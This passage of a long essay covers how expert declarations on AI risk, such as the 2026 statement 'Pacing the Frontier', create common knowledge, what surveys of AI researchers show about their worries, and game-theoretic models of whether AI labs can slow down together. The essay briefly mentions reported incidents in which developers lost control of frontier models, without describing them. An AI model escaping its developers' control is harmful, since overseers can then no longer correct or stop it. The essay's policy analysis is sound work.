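In principle, experts who share enough information about their opinions should stop disagreeing. Robert Aumann's 1976 proof of this surprising result relied on his definition of common knowledge. Suppose Ann and Bob have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information. Ann now gives extinction from AI a probability of a, Bob gives it b, and both numbers are common knowledge. Aumann's agreement theorem states that a and b must be equal, even if Ann and Bob have seen completely different evidence.

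The proof uses the possible worlds from the earlier example of three researchers:

1. Take every world that we can reach from the actual one by moving repeatedly between worlds that Ann or Bob cannot tell apart. Call this set of worlds R.
2. R consists of whole cells of Ann's information partition. Her probability of extinction must be a in every one of these cells, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge that it is a.
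3. If the probability is a in each of the cells that make up R, it is also a in R as a whole.
4. R consists of whole cells of Bob's partition too, so by the same argument the probability in R is b. Therefore a = b.

Suppose that people sign a declaration whenever they put the risk of catastrophe above 5%. A list with Ann's and Bob's names can then make it common knowledge that both put the risk above 5%, but Ann could be at 6% and Bob at 40%, because a signature doesn't include a probability. If the declaration made the experts' probabilities common knowledge, and they had a common prior, the list could not contain both optimists and pessimists.

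The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* seem to differ by about that much, which nobody could learn from their names. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he sees roughly a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse, while stressing that his numbers change from day to day. Dean Ball of OpenAI also signed, and expects things to go extraordinarily well if people show even moderate prudence. Both remarks appear in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, along with Ball's explanation that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today.

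Publishing everyone's probabilities would be more informative, but it might not bring about agreement. The common prior is a strong assumption, and two experts who start from different views of how technology usually turns out can know each other's probabilities without changing their own. Publishing them would still help a reader tell whether a thousand signatures come from people who are extremely worried or from people who want modest precautions.

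### Many signatures or a clear demand

Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted different things from it. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped it would help rival labs and countries see that all of them want to slow down. Danny Sawyer, also at Google, had doubts about pacing but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form pacing tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right thing to pace. He hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". The Decoder concluded from such comments that signing does not mean agreement.

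Other comments show an even wider range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", whereas his colleague Dylan Moore wanted the US to keep its lead and not slow while competitors advance. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". A reader can safely attribute to all the signatories only the view that the US government should help develop tools for pacing.

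An organiser can get more signatures by asking for less, but each signature then reveals less about the signer. Suppose company A thinks there is a 60% chance that company B is willing to slow down, and assume for simplicity that a willing company will slow down and an unwilling one will race. An organiser can ask B to sign either a soft statement about preparing for a slowdown or a demanding one about carrying it out. The first two rows below are invented, and the others follow from them.

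| | Soft text | Demanding text |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a willing company signs | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that an unwilling company signs | 80% | 10% |
| Overall chance that B signs | 86% | 34% |
| A's confidence in B if B signs | 63% | 88% |
| A's confidence in B if B does not sign | 43% | 45% |

B will probably sign the soft text, but that raises A's confidence only from 60% to 63%, short of the two-thirds A needs to slow. B will probably refuse the demanding text, but if it signs, A can slow with some confidence. The demanding text can do harm when trust is already high. If A had started at 70%, it would already have been willing to slow, but B's refusal would have lowered its confidence to 56%, below the threshold.

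Nate Soares thinks the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* gave up too much. In clause-by-clause remarks that thezvi reproduced, he welcomed the statement as progress and liked its clear warning about automated research and its request for help. But he objected to the opening, in which the signatories write that a better future "is not guaranteed". In his view, experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and engineers who talked about a bridge that way would look bad. He thought the reference to security measures would lead readers to believe ordinary techniques could handle the problem. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control, rather than to "buy time".

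Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version of that clause and was sad that the statement left it out. He still defended the published wording, because "stop" would have lost many signatories. He thought the phrase about emerging risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and rightly so, since people could then support preparation without endorsing a particular view of the danger. He considered the statement about as explicit as it could be without losing support, and thought the number and seniority of its signatories were important news in themselves.

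Mowshowitz has the better argument when the goal is to persuade Washington to start work on pacing tools, since officials can fund research without knowing whether Thomas or Ball is right about extinction. But his defence doesn't help much with Klingner's hope that everyone would learn that everyone else thinks a slowdown is needed. Sawyer and Achiam could sign because the text does not commit them to that view.

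### Agreeing with a statement and declining to sign it

Some people who agree with a more demanding statement still don't sign it. Another group of organisers privately circulated a short statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, mostly to technical AI safety researchers outside the frontier developers. Some declined to sign even though they thought a ban would be desirable. The organisers collected their reasons and replied to them.

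Many of the objections were to the wording. Researchers wanted to define an ambiguous term, add a favourite concern, or replace the sentence with one closer to their own view. The organisers answered that almost every potential signatory prefers a different sentence, and that any change means going back to everyone who has already signed. They suggested that researchers sign and publish their caveats separately, but conceded that a researcher who thinks the statement misrepresents her views has a good reason not to sign.

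Some researchers would not support a permanent ban, or wanted to know how governments would lift it. The organisers replied that governments can reverse any ban, and would normally do so through scientific consensus and public support. They had in mind a ban about as hard to overturn as those on human cloning or ozone-damaging chemicals. Others doubted that a ban could work, because superintelligence would be too good for governments to pass up. The organisers pointed out that people could have said the same about cloning and biological weapons.

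Some people also had personal or tactical reasons for not signing. A few did not consider themselves experts or felt that policy was outside their field. Others preferred to save the safety community's limited political influence until after a catastrophe. The organisers thought waiting was dangerous because the public takes experts' silence as a sign that they are not worried, and because people respond better to a crisis if they have prepared for it. They offered researchers who did not want to be exposed alone the option of signing only if enough of their peers did. This kind of conditional promise could also be useful to companies.

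The organisers wanted signatures, so they had an interest in describing refusals as agreement with small reservations. Some of the objections, especially the doubt that a ban could work, sound more like real disagreement. Even so, their account gives one more reason not to treat everyone missing from a list as an opponent. It also shows that readers can misunderstand even a very short text. A policymaker told one of the organisers that the 2023 extinction statement, which mentions no policy, could be read as experts asking for more money for their own research.

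One critic thought the organisers had worked in the wrong order. He advised them to first ask the most important researchers what they would be willing to sign, then write the statement from their answers, and to expect several rounds of compromise. He believed the 2023 statement was written roughly this way. Its organisers ended up with a sentence that the heads of three competing companies could all sign without saying what they would do about the risk.

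## Surveys of AI researchers before and after the letters

Dan Hendrycks thought in 2023 that many people in AI worried in private. Anonymous surveys can test this. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the last two surveys and compares them with the first. The 2022 survey ran from June to August and the 2023 survey in October, so the pause letter and the extinction statement came out in between.

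| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents (response rate) | – | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of that outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave that outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Answers to the safety research question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

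For the first question, respondents assumed that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people "will at some point exist". They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The second question was "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with the present. Safety research meant work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than at making AI more capable.

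In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and both letters, almost half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This supports Hendrycks on one point, that many more than a handful of people had this worry.

After the letters, the share fell by ten points, which is too much to be sampling error, though the two-point rise in support for safety research could easily be. The larger rise, from 49% to 68%, came before the letters, so anyone who compared only 2016 with 2023 might wrongly credit the letters with it.

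In both years Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly. In 2023, 47% of one group gave at least a 10% chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In a different group, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. The four-point gap could be chance, but answers to such questions depend heavily on their wording. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

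### How many wanted to slow down

Seven months after the pause letter, respondents to the 2023 survey chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They were told to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally".

| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
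| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The assumption about all projects removes the fear of being overtaken. For the two developers, the question is then whether both slowing is better than both racing, as it is in both payoff tables. Only 35% of these researchers thought so, and 39% wanted to go faster. Someone who prefers faster progress for everybody won't slow down just because she learns that her rivals are willing to. Most respondents did not work at frontier developers, and they were judging the speed of progress in 2023, but the result still counts somewhat against the idea that doubt about others was the only obstacle to a pause that year.

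A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% were in favour.

The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) explains that they wanted to know whether a debate dominated by a few powerful voices represented researchers' opinions. Their Responsible AI UK summary is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But an open question about the biggest worry captures what comes to mind first, and will miss people whose fear of extinction comes second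 or third. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still write that misinformation worries her most, since it is already here.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts looked at why they disagree and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The blog concludes that most researchers are unworried because they have not studied the question. That may be partly true, but people who are already worried are also more likely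 to read about it.

People with very different expectations signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Field's figures suggest that the same would happen with almost any text about "concern". The 78% includes people who could not give the usual argument for their concern.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean these experts were more alarmed than the AI Impacts respondents. In a Delphi study like this one, panellists usually see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, so the final figures may reflect what the experts learned about one another's views.

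Researchers' views on the speed of AI development seem to have shifted by the autumn of 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, compared with 35% in 2023. That would be a large change if both surveys had asked similar people the same question, but the 2023 survey did not offer "stop" as an answer. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared at the end of July 2026, and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, covered a further warning by AI pioneers and executives on 28 September. Each statement could have influenced only the researchers who answered after it appeared, and some of them would have wanted a slowdown anyway.

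### What else changed between the surveys

The letters were a small part of what happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and governments began to discuss regulation. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The estimate had moved by only one year in the previous six years.

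The share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell, even though one might expect such a revision to make people more worried, with or without a letter. The letters may have raised worry while daily use of chatbots lowered it by more, or the letters may have annoyed people and made them less worried. Two surveys are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

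The problem is worse in 2026, when several developments could have changed a researcher's mind without her having read a declaration. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described dramatic changes within a year in AI's autonomy, cyber capability and usefulness for AI research. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also mentions a July incident at OpenAI and a September call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the pace. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote in her comment that the technology has surprised her every few months, even though she keeps updating her predictions.

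In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which reports a survey of national security professionals, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that recent incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models all happened after the survey closed. She was sure they would have influenced the results. If her team had repeated the survey a few months later, after an open letter, readers might well have attributed any change in the results to the letter.

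Changes in who received the survey matter less than they appear to. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, but 58% of respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

Changes in who replies are harder to rule out. Suppose AI Impacts invited 1,000 researchers each year, and in both years 400 of them were worried, meaning they would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

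| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers who reply | 80 of 400 (20%) | 56 of 400 (14%) |
| Other researchers who reply | 90 of 600 (15%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Worried share of replies | 47% | 38% |

These invented numbers almost exactly reproduce the real response rates and the real fall from 48% to 38%, although nobody in the example changes their mind and worried people only become a little less willing to reply.

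Grace and colleagues tried to prevent nonresponse bias by keeping the invitations vague and, in 2023, offering $50 for taking part. They found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners did not dominate the sample. But these checks cannot reveal the opinions of the 85% who did not reply. The share of people who finished the survey after starting it also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023.

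At least one refusal was related to the survey's subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. If many sceptics did the same, the true level of worry is lower than the published level. A well-known letter could increase such refusals by making the survey seem political.

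Organisers can also produce agreement by choosing whom to ask. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that group, and then polled them. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

A shorter gap between the two measurements would help, because fewer other events would fall between them. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a forecasting survey with 421 respondents that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, about seven weeks rather than fourteen months. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, so Dean and Lifland could compare forecasts made before and after the announcement. Researchers could do the same with a declaration published halfway through a survey, but the early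 and late respondents would still be different people, and those who reply promptly may differ from those who need reminders.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

All the results so far concern what researchers themselves believe, but Schulman and Klingner hoped that *Pacing the Frontier* would change what people believe about each other. A flat or rising trend in the AI Impacts series therefore doesn't show whether the letters worked.

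Hardly any surveys ask about higher-order beliefs. The main exception is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. It asked respondents whether they agreed with each of a series of statements, and then what percentage of active NLP researchers they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people with at least two recent papers, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

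| Statement | Actual agreement | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| Most published research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Anonymous reviewing justifies limits on sharing papers early | 63% | 51% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

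The first row has the largest gap in the survey. Respondents thought that almost half of their colleagues believed scaling was enough, but about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling did not reflect what most researchers thought. For the second row, they suspect that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to say so in public.

All five average predictions are close to 50%, whatever the true figure was. Respondents chose among five ranges, and someone with no idea would probably pick the middle one, 40–60%. So some of these gaps may come from people who don't know what their colleagues think rather than from people who are confidently wrong. But ignorance can't explain every gap. Half of the respondents thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, so people guessing at random would have been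 about right, yet the average prediction was at least 12 points too low.

Respondents who felt sure of their predictions were no more accurate than the rest. Those who called themselves completely confident missed by 20.9 points on average, and those who were slightly confident missed by 18.5. If executives are similar, one who feels certain about opinion at a rival company may know no more about it than one who is unsure.

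Two of the statements are especially relevant to AI risk. Fifty-eight percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for the field, and the predicted share was also close to half, so researchers knew that their colleagues were divided. Thirty-six percent found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, though some who disagreed objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison. The scaling question had the biggest gap between predicted and actual agreement, so the error for the catastrophe question was smaller than 30 points. There was room for pluralistic ignorance about catastrophe, but less than about scaling.

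Michael and colleagues recognized that publishing such results changes what researchers know about each other's views. Thanks to the survey, they wrote, "we can know that we know" that AGI is controversial. A published survey with paired questions can therefore create some of the common knowledge that a declaration would, and unlike a declaration, it also counts the people who disagree.

The survey took place in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT, so it can serve as a baseline. Repeating its questions about AGI and catastrophe would be an easy way to find out whether NLP researchers now know each other's views better. AE Studio also surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, but people who work on AI safety full-time are probably among the least likely to think they are alone in worrying.

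Other surveys have asked related questions but have not addressed this subject directly. AI Impacts asked to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55% said largely or almost entirely, down from 59% in 2022. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the respondents who saw the misunderstanding question were typical, at least 13% of them held both views. They may have thought that the public worries for the wrong reasons while experts like themselves worry for the right ones, or that hardly any experts worried. "People" could mean the public or experts, so the answers don't show which they believed.

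*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists who answer questions every month. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that, for one question, respondents predicted what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matched events. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected.

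What experts believe can be very different from what they expect other experts to say. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate would still answer 23% for rapid progress if she expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. A research institute can confuse the two, so newspaper readers surely can as well.

Researchers may also misjudge one another because the worried ones behave normally. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic recalls that people in the field became cautious about futuristic predictions after earlier overpromising damaged its reputation. He adds that some colleagues, when asked, say they are sure AI will soon be better than people at all mental work, but carry on with their lives as if nothing had changed. A colleague who never asked them would think they expected nothing unusual.

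### A study that could measure the effect

A better study would follow the same people before and after a declaration and show only some of them the list of signatories. The participants should include staff at frontier developers, since their companies would have to slow down, as well as researchers in China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* similarly proposes a survey of Chinese and American experts on AI risks.

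*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that such a survey would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but might reveal unexpected agreement between countries. Only 3% of respondents to the NLP survey were from China, compared with 9% of the members of the field's main association.

Each participant would answer four questions, here for someone at company A:

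1. Would you support a slowdown at A if B slowed too?
2. What percentage of B's staff would say yes to the same question about B?
3. What would B's staff, on average, guess about the percentage at A?
4. How likely is it that B would actually slow if it expected A to?

The first question measures her own view, and the next two measure second- and third-order beliefs. The fourth comes closest to measuring p, the confidence that must exceed two-thirds in the running example. This question is separate because B's staff could all be willing even if its board is not. Participants should be able to give any number from 0 to 100, not just choose a range, and say how sure they are. As in the Saudi experiment, the researchers could pay for accurate guesses on the second and third questions, since they would be collecting the true answers anyway.

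The researchers would then randomly assign participants to three groups. A control group would answer the questions again without seeing the list. A private group would see the list, with the number of signatories at each company, but would not be told who else was seeing it. A public group would see the same list and be told that participants at all the companies were seeing it at the same time and had been told the same thing. Comparing the private group with the control group would show what people learn from the list. Comparing the public group with the private group would show what publicity adds, which is what the common knowledge claim is about.

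The following numbers are invented, but they are roughly what we should expect if Klingner is right.

| Average answer | Control | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a slowdown at A if B slows | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Guess about B's staff | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Guess about what B's staff think of A's | 35% | 40% | 55% |
| Chance that B would slow | 50% | 58% | 68% |

Nobody's own opinion changes. Seeing the names corrects a mistaken belief about B's staff, and publicity corrects another about what B's staff believe about A's staff. The last figure passes two-thirds only in the public group. If the last row stayed at 50% in all three groups while the two rows above it rose, the declaration would have created something close to common knowledge among the staff without making anyone expect a slowdown. If the first row rose, the declaration would be working by persuasion.

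The experiment needs information that the control group has not seen, so a list already widely publicised would not work. The organisers could give the experimenters the final list a few days before publication. After publication, the experimenters could instead use something that few people have looked up, such as the share of signatories in each company's safety and product teams. They would also have to randomise by office or team, because colleagues talk to each other.

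The study would be large but feasible. Predictions in the NLP survey were off by about 20 points on average, which suggests that individual guesses have a standard deviation of around 25 points. With that much variation, the study would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, and about 400 for a five-point effect. Surveying everyone both before and after the list appears would roughly halve these numbers if people's first answers predict their second ones fairly well. Randomising whole teams rather than individuals would increase them.

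Respondents also give up nothing by answering anonymously, so the study should include a choice that requires them to give something up. For example, participants could choose between a cash payment and adding their names to a pledge to stop work if enough of their peers do. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying researchers at seven American and Chinese developers as the first step towards such a pledge.

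There are too few chief executives for an experiment of this kind. The researchers could interview executives and board members before and after the declaration and ask each what they think the others would do, but they couldn't learn much by dividing a dozen people into three groups and comparing averages. Staff would also need to trust that their employers will never see individual answers. Every company would learn from the published results what the others' employees think, so the researchers should collect their last round of answers before they publish anything.

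## Whether doubt about rivals is what stops developers from slowing down

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks one developer should slow down alone. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let the leading labs slow down together. According to a summary by Fudan University, it argued that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less. That is true in either of the games the developers might be in. Doubt about rivals is the obstacle only in the assurance game, where each developer would slow down if it were sure enough that the others would too.

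### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Axios, which called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma in July 2026, reported that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Fortune (2026) described labs that compete to look careful but fear losing customers to a more capable rival. These rewards remain when rivals slow down, and a lab that kept racing alone might collect more of them, which could push its payoff above the 4 it would get from a joint slowdown.

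*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes a military version of the argument by the writer Hunter Ash in order to rebut it. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, so each side can deter the other. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so a side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He thinks restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50%.

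*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, concluding that players race however large the catastrophe is. The reason is that a catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike, so it cancels out when a player compares its options. We can see the cancelling in the running example. Start with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone racer gets 5, and suppose that if anyone races there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both developers with −5. If B races, A's averages are:

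- racing: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6
- slowing: 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1

The disaster takes 1 from each line. A disaster a hundred times worse would take 100 from each, and A would still race.

The cancelling depends on who bears the risk. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that cuts corners moves 1.5 steps forward each round instead of 1, but the resulting risk of a setback falls only on the winner. Caution therefore protects a company in that game, but it cannot protect A from a disaster caused by B.

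### What changes when the rival slows

If B slows, A alone decides whether there is any risk. A then gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 from racing and 4 from slowing. The full table is again an assurance game.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| A races | 3, −1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

So the cancelling argument holds for a developer that already expects its rival to race, but it doesn't explain why the developer would expect this. The next table varies the danger and the stakes. Its second and third columns show the payoffs if no disaster happens.

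| Chance of disaster | Prize for racing alone | Payoff for falling behind | Lone racer's average | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 | none |
| 20% | 5 | 0 | 3 | 62% |
| 20% | 8 | 0 | 5.4 | none |
| 40% | 8 | 0 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | −2 | 3 | 76% |

"None" means that A races even if it is certain B will slow. A bigger prize can bring back the prisoner's dilemma, and a bigger danger can remove it again. A worse defeat doesn't change the payoff from racing alone, so it can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean A must be more confident that B will slow before A slows too.

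*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple formula for the point where the game changes. Let W be the gain from winning with an AI that works as intended, D the harm if the winner loses control of it, and q the probability of that. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds alone gets (1 − q)W − qD on average, which is below 0 when

q > W/(W + D)

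The game changes at a 10% risk of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if doom is 99 times as bad. The post's author considers nine a conservative figure. A commenter objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from ageing and death may value winning far more than this ratio implies.

The same assumptions give the confidence threshold, which is (1 − q)W/(qD). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side needs to be 100% sure that its rival will slow down too at a 10% risk, 63% sure at 15%, and 44% sure at 20%. So just past the crossover, an agreement is possible in theory but very easy to upset.

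The post reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of doom at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". For a joint halt to be stable, someone who puts the risk at 2% would have to regard doom as 49 times as bad as winning is good.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, offers a similar example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). A country's leaders think extinction is 50% likely if their country builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if their competitor does, and 10% likely if neither rushes. If the competitor is going to rush, they should too. If it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which Carlsmith thinks can easily outweigh the benefits of leading.

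Whether to rush when your competitor goes slow depends on how much you would mind them winning. Suppose a surviving world led by you is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and, if neither side rushes, the surviving world is halfway between one led by you and one led by them. If a world led by them is worth 0.2, Carlsmith's risk figures make going slow together worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, slightly more than the 0.5 from rushing alone. If you consider their victory as bad as extinction, going slow together is worth only 0.45, so rushing is better and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

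Confidence in its own caution can also stop a developer from slowing down. A developer that believed its own project carried a 10% risk rather than 50% would have little reason to hold back, even if everybody else did. This is awkward for companies founded on the idea that careful people should build AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". That is surely true, but a developer that thinks it chooses better than its rivals has a reason to race that no declaration of shared concern will remove.

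### An easy coordination problem?

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that the incentives are as harsh as people assume. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. In her analogy, several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can, each afraid that another will get the treasure first. A city has no reason to pull in a bigger horse just because the others are hurrying, if the horses might be full of soldiers.

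Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions why coordination should be difficult. Four of the people supposedly trapped in the race, Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have said that AI is very dangerous. They are rich, powerful and unusually good at getting things done, and one was a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if they talked and decided they wanted one. She recognises that they would also need China's leader to agree, but sees no sign that anyone has tried hard to persuade him.

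But if coordinating would be that easy for developers, their failure to try it before 2026 suggests that at least some of them preferred to race.

Events later that year gave her some support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development, and that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours. But Amodei wrote that American companies could slow only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He seems to think the American labs are in an assurance game with each other, within a larger contest against China, which he does not yet trust to slow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also lists the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles, and knowing that other labs are worried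 removes neither of these.

### Models in which companies choose their speed

Real developers can go at half speed, change their minds and watch one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose a speed at every moment, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

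Let λ be the rate at which disaster strikes while the firms are ahead of safety, suitably averaged. Looking at strategies that depend only on where the firms and safety research currently stand, Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

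With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A firm's expectations about its rival make much difference only between these boundaries. Below 0.5 the firms race however much they trust each other, and above 1 a firm gains from at least a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows.

The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so doubt about rivals matters most when a rival's progress badly harms a firm. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, so a danger that was previously too small to make any firm slow down is now enough for pacing.

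In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Slowing until the rival catches up, and then racing, costs the leader only about 1.5% of its expected profits. The firms in the model care about disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about everyone else.

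*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states, one ahead of the other, that can each pause or race, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states can end up in any of four situations, depending on how bad they think losing control would be, how much winning is worth and how far apart they are. Both may pause out of self-interest. Both may race because they fear the rival's victory more than disaster, which is most likely when they are nearly level. They may be in an assurance game, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Or the leader may prefer to pause while the state behind sees an opportunity and races. Assurance about the other side's intentions helps only in the assurance game. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*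 also allows for an assurance game as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel and colleagues list the 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement among the evidence that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, so they have some interest in believing its letter mattered. If the paper is right, the letter and the statement helped mainly by changing the payoffs rather than by creating common knowledge.

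### Five developers

Coordination is harder with more players, even if all of them are in an assurance game. Suppose there are five developers and a slowdown works only if everyone joins. Each developer gets 4 if all five slow, and 0 if it slows while any other races. A developer that races gets 3 if the other four slow and 2 if at least one of them races. The threshold is still two-thirds, but it now applies to the chance that all four rivals slow.

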